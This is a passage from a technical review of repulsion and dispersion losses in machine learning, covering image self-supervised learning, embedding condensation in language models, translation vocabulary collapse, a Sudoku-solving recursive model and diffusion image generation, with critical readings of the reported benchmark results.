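Hypersolid repels only vectors that are close together. Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo compared it with other methods on six datasets. Its results differed greatly between small and large datasets. On CIFAR-100, its linear-probe accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 43.3% for VICReg, 39.9% for SimCLR and 53.1% for a network trained with labels. On Food-101, it scored 71.3%, level with supervised training and 5.6 points above VICReg. But on full ImageNet it scored 55.6%, the lowest of the methods compared.

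Hypersolid's lead on CIFAR-100 is less impressive because the baselines are low. Fang and colleagues got 63.4% from SimCLR with the same type of network, 8.3 points higher than Hypersolid's result, though they trained it for longer. Hypersolid also used eight altered copies of each image, while SimCLR uses two.

The low ImageNet score is uncertain too. The standard test uses only the centre of each image. When Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo tested Hypersolid without this cropping, its accuracy rose to 61.1%. The accuracy of a version without the weak penalty on vector length fell from 60.4% to 56.0%, so which version scores higher depends on whether the images are cropped.

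In the controlled experiments on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 3.3% when only copies of the same image repelled each other, 43.5% when only different images did, and 55.1% with both kinds of repulsion. Preventing collapse therefore depends mainly on repulsion between different images, but pushing copies apart also improves accuracy in this method.

They also varied the range of the repulsion. Accuracy was highest (55.9%) when vectors repelled each other only within about 32 degrees. It fell to 52.2% at a range of 84 degrees, which includes most pairs of images not already close to perpendicular, and to 49.2% at 13 degrees. On ImageNet-100, somewhat longer ranges, about 41 to 60 degrees, worked best, so the best range seems to depend on the data.

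### Do better-spread features mean better accuracy?

Hypersolid's ImageNet comparison also shows whether the methods with the best-spread features are the most accurate. SwAV and DINO train a network to match copies of an image to the same prototypes, and ReSA uses clusters that form in the features during training. All the networks are ResNet-50s trained for 100 epochs.

| Method | Effective rank | Average angle between images | Linear probe | k-NN |
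|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSA | 1,553 | 77.6° | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| SwAV | 1,396 | 74.6° | 66.2% | 50.2% |
| VICReg | 1,387 | 74.9° | 62.7% | 47.1% |
| SimCLR | 1,372 | 74.4° | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 1,292 | 66.4° | 59.7% | 46.2% |
| BYOL | 1,085 | 61.0° | 61.8% | 45.9% |
| Hypersolid | 1,013 | 83.5° | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| DINO | 933 | 56.2° | 64.4% | 51.3% |
| Hypersolid without length penalty | 800 | 72.0° | 60.4% | 47.0% |

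Effective rank does not reliably predict which method is more accurate. DINO has a lower effective rank than SimCLR (933 versus 1,372), but its accuracy is 2.4 points higher under a linear probe and 5.7 points higher in k-NN. The average angle is no more reliable. Hypersolid has the widest angle and the lowest linear-probe accuracy, while DINO has the narrowest angle and the second-highest accuracy.

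A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Across these nine networks, the rank correlation between effective rank and linear-probe accuracy is 0.33, which could easily be chance with so few networks. The rank correlation between the average angle and linear-probe accuracy is −0.25.

Fang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 look very different. Across the eight methods they trained without an added loss, the correlation between low W₂ and high accuracy is 0.93. One reason may be that they measured the embeddings, whereas Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo measured the backbone features. Another may be that W₂ and effective rank summarize the spectrum differently.

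Another reason is that the ImageNet comparison combines networks from several sources, with different batch sizes and settings. Its Barlow Twins network scored 59.7%, but Mordacq and colleagues list 67.7% for Barlow Twins with the same architecture and number of epochs. That 8-point difference is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table.

Even the strong correlation on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence that better spread causes higher accuracy. Barlow Twins has better-spread representations than MoCo v2 and is more accurate, but giving MoCo v2 a similar spread closed less than half of the accuracy gap.

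Relying on rank can also lead to a worse choice of network within a single training run. Kakati used RankMe to pick the best saved version of a network from the runs in which the features declined, and the selected version always came from the start of the decline or later. Probes for the known properties of the images explained a median of 21 percentage points less of the variance with that version than with the best one. Keeping the last version reduced the variance explained by the same amount.

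## Do repulsion losses help language, reasoning and image-generation models?

Repulsion losses have improved language models, translation systems, puzzle solvers and image generators, mostly by small amounts. The one very large improvement is in a type of translation model whose vectors collapse to a single point without them.

Unlike an image encoder, these models are used for their output, such as the next word, a translation, a solved puzzle or a picture. The repulsion loss is added to the main loss and acts on vectors inside the model. It needs no positive pairs, because the main loss already rises if those vectors lose information that the output depends on.

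### The narrow cone of token vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector for every token. In the later layers of some models, these vectors all point in nearly the same direction.

Vectors in a cone can still differ in many dimensions. Suppose each token vector is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. Each token vector then has length √10, and any two have a dot product of 9, so their cosine is 0.9. Subtracting the shared vector lowers the cosine to 0 without changing the covariance matrix.

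*Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls the cone "embedding condensation". The researchers ran 100 passages of text through models of different sizes and computed the cosine between every pair of token vectors in the same passage. In GPT2, the smallest model of its family, almost all the cosines in the deeper layers were close to 1. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights, showed a milder form of this pattern. In the much larger GPT2-xl and Qwen3-32B, the cosines either stayed moderate or rose and then gradually fell.

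To check that size was responsible, Liu and colleagues trained four GPT2-like models that differed only in the width of one type of layer. The wider models condensed less. The study's main statistic is the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its mean cosine, which measures how consistently the cosine rises but not how high it gets. A model whose mean cosine rose steadily from 0.01 to 0.05 would therefore get the highest possible score. The average cosine in the last few layers was also lower in wider models, though the trend was less clear.

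However, larger models do not always have more even vectors. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the fixed vectors that six large models assign to their tokens, before any layer processes them. GPT-OSS-120B's vectors were about 60 times more uneven than those of the next most uneven model.

Training does not seem to cause the cone. Liu and colleagues examined saved versions of Olmo-3, a model with 7 billion weights, and found that condensation was strongest before training and weakened during it. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, did not reliably reduce condensation. They explain that distillation constrains the small model's output but not the vectors inside it.

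### The dispersion loss

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to push apart the token vectors of each passage, in every layer, with the loss

L = log Σᵢ≠ⱼ exp(−θᵢⱼ/(πτ))

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between two token vectors in radians and τ is the temperature. They add 0.1 times this loss to the usual loss for predicting the next token.

At their setting of τ = 1, the exponential falls only from 1 for identical directions to 0.37 for opposite ones, so close pairs do not dominate the repulsion as they do in the Gaussian loss. Averaging over pairs instead of summing shifts the loss only by a constant, and makes it 0 at complete collapse and about −0.5 for random directions in many dimensions. Two equal clusters at opposite points already give −0.38, which is 76% of the way to −0.5. For vectors spread evenly over k dimensions, the loss is approximately −0.5 + 0.05/k. Using more dimensions therefore barely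 lowers the loss, which mainly removes the shared direction that produces the cone.

Liu and colleagues tested the repulsion loss by training existing models on another 200 million tokens. The table gives average scores on ten language benchmarks over three random seeds. Of the two rival methods, one adds random noise to the token vectors and the other periodically resets the model's table of input vectors.

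| Model | Before | Ordinary loss | With noise | With resets | With dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.15 | 35.36 | 35.61 |
| GPT2-medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 38.16 | 38.13 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 46.17 | 46.79 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 53.78 | 53.89 | 55.68 |

The dispersion loss improved the average by 0.7 to 1.5 points over ordinary training and took 3–5% more computing time. The rival methods help to show whether any disturbance during training would produce a similar gain. For GPT2 and Qwen3-0.6B, resets alone produced more than half of the gain. For the other two models, both rival methods did worse than ordinary training, so disturbance alone does not explain their improvement.

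The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Liu and colleagues chose the weight and temperature using the same ten benchmarks they used to measure the gains. For GPT2, the chosen setting improved the average by 0.66 points, while the six other settings they tried improved it by 0.32 to 0.47.

Applying the loss only to the later half of GPT2's layers worked better than applying it only to the earlier half. Condensation is stronger in the later layers, so this result supports the idea that the loss helps by reducing condensation.

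Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens, once with the dispersion loss and once without. The average score across ten benchmarks was 36.01 with the loss and 34.84 without it. Scores were higher with the loss on six benchmarks and lower on four. More than 60% of the total gain came from TruthfulQA, where the score was 7.4 points higher. The average gain on the other nine benchmarks was 0.5 points. With only one run of each version, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

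### Do better language models have more spread-out vectors?

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* that a model's final-layer vectors were more spread out for passages it predicted well. They sorted 100,000 passages by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability, and measured spread by the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the vectors. The pattern appeared in several model families and was stronger in deeper layers.

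This correlation compares easy and hard passages within one model, so it does not show that spreading out a model's vectors would improve the model. Li and colleagues tested this more directly by adding a loss that pushes vectors apart during training. This lowered perplexity, both on the kind of text used for training and on other kinds.

They also checked whether training separates only unrelated contexts. They collected 500 groups of 100 contexts, where every context in a group continues with the same ten words. As a model with about a billion weights learned to predict text, the distances grew both between groups and within them. Useful training can therefore spread out even closely related contexts.

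Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, found a much less reliable relationship. They trained 108 small language models, varying the size, amount of data, batch size, learning rate and weight decay, and measured the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. The best models often had a high effective rank, but models with nearly the same loss could differ in effective rank by a factor of two or more.

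The training settings explain much of this variation. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank but did not always improve performance. Low weight decay reduced the rank and had mixed effects on performance. Mean cosine added little information because it varied consistently with effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that these measures mostly reflect training choices and should be compared only between models trained the same way.

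Kulkarni and colleagues also tested an earlier claim that low rank makes small models get worse late in training. Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, does get worse as its rank drops sharply. They trained a model with the same configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. Another version, trained with smaller batches and less data, had a much lower rank but no rise in loss. Low rank is therefore not enough to cause the decline.

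Low rank mattered more when Kulkarni and colleagues quantized the models, which means storing their weights with less precision. The lowest-rank models lost the most performance, especially at the smallest size.

### Evidence that less even features can do better

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) argues that many language models do better when their features are less isotropic, meaning that variance is less equal across directions. Mean cosine does not measure this kind of isotropy because it depends only on the average vector.

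They built a training loss from IsoScore*, a score that is 1 for a flat spectrum and 0 when all the variance lies in one direction. A batch has too few vectors to estimate a large covariance matrix reliably, so they combine the batch's matrix with one calculated from 250,000 token vectors. The training loss is

L = task loss + λ(1 − IsoScore*)

A positive λ makes the features more even and a negative λ makes them less even.

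Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, adapting each trained model to nine language tasks one at a time, with five random seeds for each. A negative λ gave higher scores than ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 comparisons, an equal score in one and lower scores in five, with an average gain of about 0.35 points. Making the features more even tended to lower scores.

The average gain is small, and the method had a tuning advantage over ordinary fine-tuning because Rudman and Eickhoff chose among several values for two extra settings, λ and the one that combines the covariance matrices. The trend across values of λ is better evidence than the gain at the best value, though the trend varied by task and was weak for ALBERT on two tasks.

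They suggest that classification benefits from tight clusters, and that spreading vectors evenly works against this. Neural collapse involves a similar trade-off, since compact classes help with the original task but lose details that other tasks need. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) makes a similar point about text. Studies have found that more isotropic vectors help with comparing or retrieving texts but not necessarily with clustering them, so the best level of isotropy depends on the task.

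Liu and colleagues' results do not directly contradict this. Their dispersion loss mainly removes a shared direction, and removing it can leave the covariance matrix unchanged, as in the cone example. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) measures the two properties separately, using mean cosine for how concentrated the vectors are and IsoScore for how evenly their variance is distributed.

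But the different measures do not fully explain the disagreement. Rudman and Eickhoff also tested CosReg, which penalizes the mean cosine between the last layer's vectors. It moved the average vector towards zero but left the features almost as uneven as possible, with IsoScore* values below 0.01. Task scores were about 0.7 points lower on average than with ordinary fine-tuning. Removing a shared direction therefore seemed to help in Liu and colleagues' experiments but not in these.

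The stage of training may explain this. A model predicting the next token has to distinguish thousands of possible tokens, while most of Rudman and Eickhoff's tasks have only a few classes. CosReg also acted on one layer rather than all layers, and its weight was fixed at 1. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that fine-tuning changes a model rapidly, in few steps, and that encouraging isotropy throughout the original training could work differently.

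### Translation

Tokarchuk and colleagues tested repulsion at three places in a translation model. An encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder uses them to produce one vector for each token of the translation. The model chooses the next token by comparing each decoder vector with a table of vocabulary vectors, one for each possible token. Vocabulary vectors for rare tokens tend to collapse towards one another, which makes the tokens hard to tell apart.

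Tokarchuk and colleagues pushed vectors apart with sliced dispersion, the loss that compares the vectors' angles on random great circles with evenly spaced angles. When they applied it to the vocabulary, they sampled only from the rarer half. They trained a base model and a larger one on 34 million English–German sentence pairs. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

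| Model and repelled vectors | English to German, 2018 | English to German, 2019 | German to English, 2018 | German to English, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, none | 41.9 | 31.7 | 43.0 | 39.3 |
| Large, decoder output | 41.6 | 31.7 | 42.5 | 39.0 |
| Large, vocabulary | 42.6 | 32.6 | 43.2 | 39.2 |
| Base, none | 40.9 | 30.9 | 41.7 | 37.8 |
| Base, decoder output | 40.4 | 30.6 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
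| Base, vocabulary | 41.2 | 31.2 | 41.5 | 37.8 |
| Base, encoder output | 40.7 | 31.1 | 42.0 | 37.8 |

Repelling the vocabulary vectors helped the large model translate into German but made little difference when it translated from German. Repelling the decoder output lowered the score in seven of eight tests and left it unchanged in the eighth. Tokarchuk and colleagues had found no clear sign of collapse in the decoder output, so there was little for repulsion to fix.

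A breakdown by token frequency shows that the gain came from rare tokens. Without repulsion, the large English-to-German model never correctly produced tokens with a frequency below 100 (an F1 score of 0), but it got some of them right with repulsion on the vocabulary. German to English had fewer rare tokens, which probably explains the smaller gain there.

Spreading the vocabulary vectors also made the decoder output less varied, but translation still improved. Translation can therefore improve without more spread throughout the model.

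On a much smaller Romanian–English dataset, with 612,000 sentence pairs, pushing the vocabulary's vectors apart improved the base model by 0.4 and 0.5 BLEU on two tests, and the large model by 0.4 and 0.2.

Tokarchuk and colleagues also tested whether repulsion still helps after quantization. With 16-bit numbers, the large English-to-German model scored 31.7 BLEU without repulsion and 32.6 with it, the same as at full precision. When they stored most of the weights as 8-bit integers, the scores fell to 27.5 and 28.0. The model trained with repulsion was still better, though it lost slightly more BLEU. On COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, it had a larger advantage at this precision (0.813 against 0.745). Tokarchuk and colleagues see no clear evidence that repulsion makes a model more robust to quantization.

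### Translation models that predict vectors

Repulsion has a much larger effect in continuous-output translation. Instead of giving every token in the vocabulary a score, this kind of model predicts a vector and then looks up the token with the closest vocabulary vector. Its training loss is

1 − cos(predicted vector, vector of the correct token)

If the vocabulary vectors are trainable, making them all identical reduces this loss to zero, but the model can then no longer tell tokens apart. Researchers have usually avoided this by freezing the vocabulary vectors. A pull-only loss allows the same shortcut for images.

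Tokarchuk and colleagues compared frozen and trained vocabulary vectors on German-to-English translation.

| Starting vocabulary vectors | Frozen | Trained without repulsion | Trained with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.2 |
| From an ordinary translation model | 32.9 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| From a translation model trained with repulsion | 36.6 | 0.0 | 30.9 |

Without repulsion, BLEU was zero whenever training could change the vocabulary vectors. Their mean cosine reached 1 and their spherical variance fell to 0, so the vectors had collapsed completely. Repulsion prevented the collapse, but freezing the vectors worked better for all three starting points.

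Repulsion worked best here when used indirectly. Tokarchuk and colleagues first trained an ordinary translation model with repulsion, then froze its vocabulary vectors and used them as targets for the continuous-output model. This scored 3.7 points higher than using frozen vectors from a model trained without repulsion, but still below the ordinary large model, which scored 39.3 on the same test.

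### A small model that solves Sudoku

The Contraction Mapping Model repeatedly updates a hidden state with two parts, z_L for intermediate work and z_H for the current answer. Each part contains a vector for every cell of the puzzle. A small network updates z_L several times using z_H and the puzzle's input vectors, then uses z_L to update z_H. After several cycles, an output layer turns z_H into a filled grid. Because the model uses the same weights at every step, it can carry out a long calculation with only 5 million weights.

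The design builds on the Tiny Recursive Model from *Less is More* (2025). That model solved 87.4% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme when training calculated gradients through a full cycle of updates, but 56.5% when it calculated them through only the last steps, so training details can make a large difference to this kind of model.

Es'kin and Smorkalov apply their squared-cosine repulsion loss to z_H and to the input vectors. Each term has a weight of 1,000, compared with 1 for the loss on the answer. A typical cosine of 0.03 between puzzles would therefore add about 1 to the total loss, so training strongly favors removing any direction that all the puzzles share.

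The table compares the two tests of repulsion with other changes to the training or the model.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Repulsion on the state | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Repulsion on the input, with repulsion on the state already in use | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| More updates of the state | 80.3% | 84.1% |
| Three gradient calculations per weight update instead of one | 78.8% | 81.8% |
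| Equilibrium losses | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| A bounded activation function in the Tiny Recursive Model | 69.6% | 81.8% |
| The same activation function in the Contraction Mapping Model | 90.1% | 79.4% |

Repulsion improved accuracy by 2.3 points in one test and 2.1 in the other, but Es'kin and Smorkalov report only one figure for each setting. Two of their results, 80.5% and 78.8%, appear to come from identical settings, so a difference of nearly two points may not be meaningful. The evidence for repulsion on the input is somewhat stronger, because five runs that used it with slightly different batch settings scored between 89.9% and 90.5%, compared with 88.0% without it.

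The model reached its highest accuracy, 93.7%, after Es'kin and Smorkalov also added random noise to the state, used an equilibrium loss that penalizes any change when a finished state is updated again, and collected gradients over many more steps before each weight update. They did not test this version without repulsion, nor did they do so for their 0.26-million-weight maze model, which reached 82.2%.

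They report no effective rank, mean cosine or other measure of collapse, with or without repulsion. The accuracy gains are therefore compatible with less collapse, but they do not show that there was any collapse without repulsion.

### Image generation without positive pairs

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Wang and He (2025), in *Diffuse and Disperse*, add a repulsion loss to the features of one of the network's intermediate layers:

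L = log [average over pairs of exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/τ)]

This is the uniformity loss without scaling each vector to length one. The vector zᵢ contains all the features of one noisy image at that layer. The usual denoising loss stays the same.

Wang and He trained their models on ImageNet and measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). They also tested contrastive losses, using two noisy copies of one image as the positive pair, with noise levels that were either independent or nearly equal. The model without any extra loss, SiT-B/2, had an FID of 36.49.

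| Form of the loss | Contrastive, independent noise | Contrastive, similar noise | Repulsion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of squared distance | 43.66 | 36.57 | 32.35 |
| Exponential of cosine | 41.62 | 34.83 | 34.33 |
| Penalty on pairs closer than a margin | 43.02 | 35.14 | 33.93 |
| Penalty on covariance | 37.85 | 35.87 | 35.82 |

All four repulsion losses improved FID, and each did better than its contrastive version. Pulling the copies together made the images much worse when their noise levels could differ freely. Wang and He suggest that aligning copies with very different noise levels interferes with learning. This is plausible because a network that removes noise depends on information about how much there is, and alignment would erase that information.

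The loss improved FID by a similar amount across settings. Applying it to any one of the six layers tested gave an FID between 32.35 and 33.64, and applying it to all layers gave 32.05. A wide range of weights and temperatures gave FIDs between 32.10 and 33.90.

The loss still helped larger and better-trained models. Without guidance, which steers each image towards its class, it lowered the FID of SiT-XL/2, the largest model, from 18.46 to 15.95 at 80 epochs and from 8.99 to 8.08 at 800. With guidance and the longest training, it lowered FID from 2.06 to 1.97. It also lowered the FID of MeanFlow, a model that generates an image in one step, from 3.43 to 3.21.

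REPA, a method that aligns a diffusion model's features with those of a trained image encoder, did better still, with an FID of 1.80 on SiT-XL/2. But its encoder, DINOv2, was trained on 142 million images, while Wang and He's loss needs no other model or data.

Wang and He do not measure collapse either. They attribute the improvement mainly to regularization, meaning constraints that help a model avoid overfitting its training data, and note that the gains tended to be larger for stronger models, which are more prone to overfitting. But longer training should also increase overfitting, and the gain for SiT-XL/2 without guidance shrank from 2.51 to 0.91 as training went from 80 to 800 epochs. This is weak evidence against their explanation, because the model trained for longer also had less room to improve.

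The cosine version, which can change only the directions of the vectors, gained 2.16 points, about half of the 4.14 points gained with squared distance. Squared distance also rewards longer vectors, and Wang and He found that the features became longer throughout the network, even in layers where they had not applied the loss. Some of the benefit may therefore come from length and not from better use of the available directions.

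Liu and colleagues adapted this loss for language models and got a different result. Their angle-based dispersion loss beat a squared-distance version in all four models they tested. With the squared-distance version, extra training lowered Qwen3-1.7B's benchmark average from 53.18 to 46.22. They attribute this version's instability to the difficulty of balancing repulsion against a penalty on the vectors' length, which they added to stop the vectors from growing without limit. Whether to scale vectors to length one seems to depend on the kind of model.

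### Reduced collapse or general regularization?

The table compares the gains across these uses. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because a 3% improvement means something different for each score.

| Model | Direct evidence of collapse | Without repulsion | With repulsion | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, extra training | High cosines in later layers | 45.93 | 47.45 | +3.3% |
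| Qwen3-0.6B, from scratch | High cosines in later layers | 34.84 | 36.01 | +3.4% |
| English-to-German translation, 2019 | Failure on rare tokens | 31.7 BLEU | 32.6 BLEU | +2.8% |
| Continuous-output translation | All vocabulary vectors identical | 0.0 BLEU | 33.2 BLEU | – |
| Sudoku, repulsion on the state | None reported | 81.8% | 84.1% | +2.8% |
| SiT-B/2 image generation | None reported | 36.49 FID | 32.35 FID | −11.3% (better) |

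Reduced collapse clearly explains the gains from repulsion losses only in continuous-output translation, where the model produces nothing useful until something keeps its vocabulary vectors apart. It is also a plausible explanation in ordinary translation, where repulsion helps most with rare tokens, and helps when applied to the vocabulary but does harm when applied to the decoder output. A general regularizer would not obviously produce either pattern.

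For language models, both explanations are probably partly true. Repulsion worked better in the layers with more condensation, but periodic resets achieved much of the same gain in two of the four models. Rudman and Eickhoff's small gains from making features less even are another reason for caution, because they suggest that an extra loss with a carefully chosen weight can improve scores slightly even when it pushes features in the direction opposite to repulsion.

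The largest relative gain is in image generation, from a model with no demonstrated collapse that was trained without weight decay. Wang and He followed the original training recipe, so their comparison is fair, but it leaves open whether a more ordinary regularizer would have done as well. Distinguishing a benefit specific to repulsion from a general benefit of regularization would require tuning such a regularizer as carefully as the repulsion loss and tracking the spectrum of the features under both. This experiment would take little compute on the Sudoku model, which has only 5 million weights.
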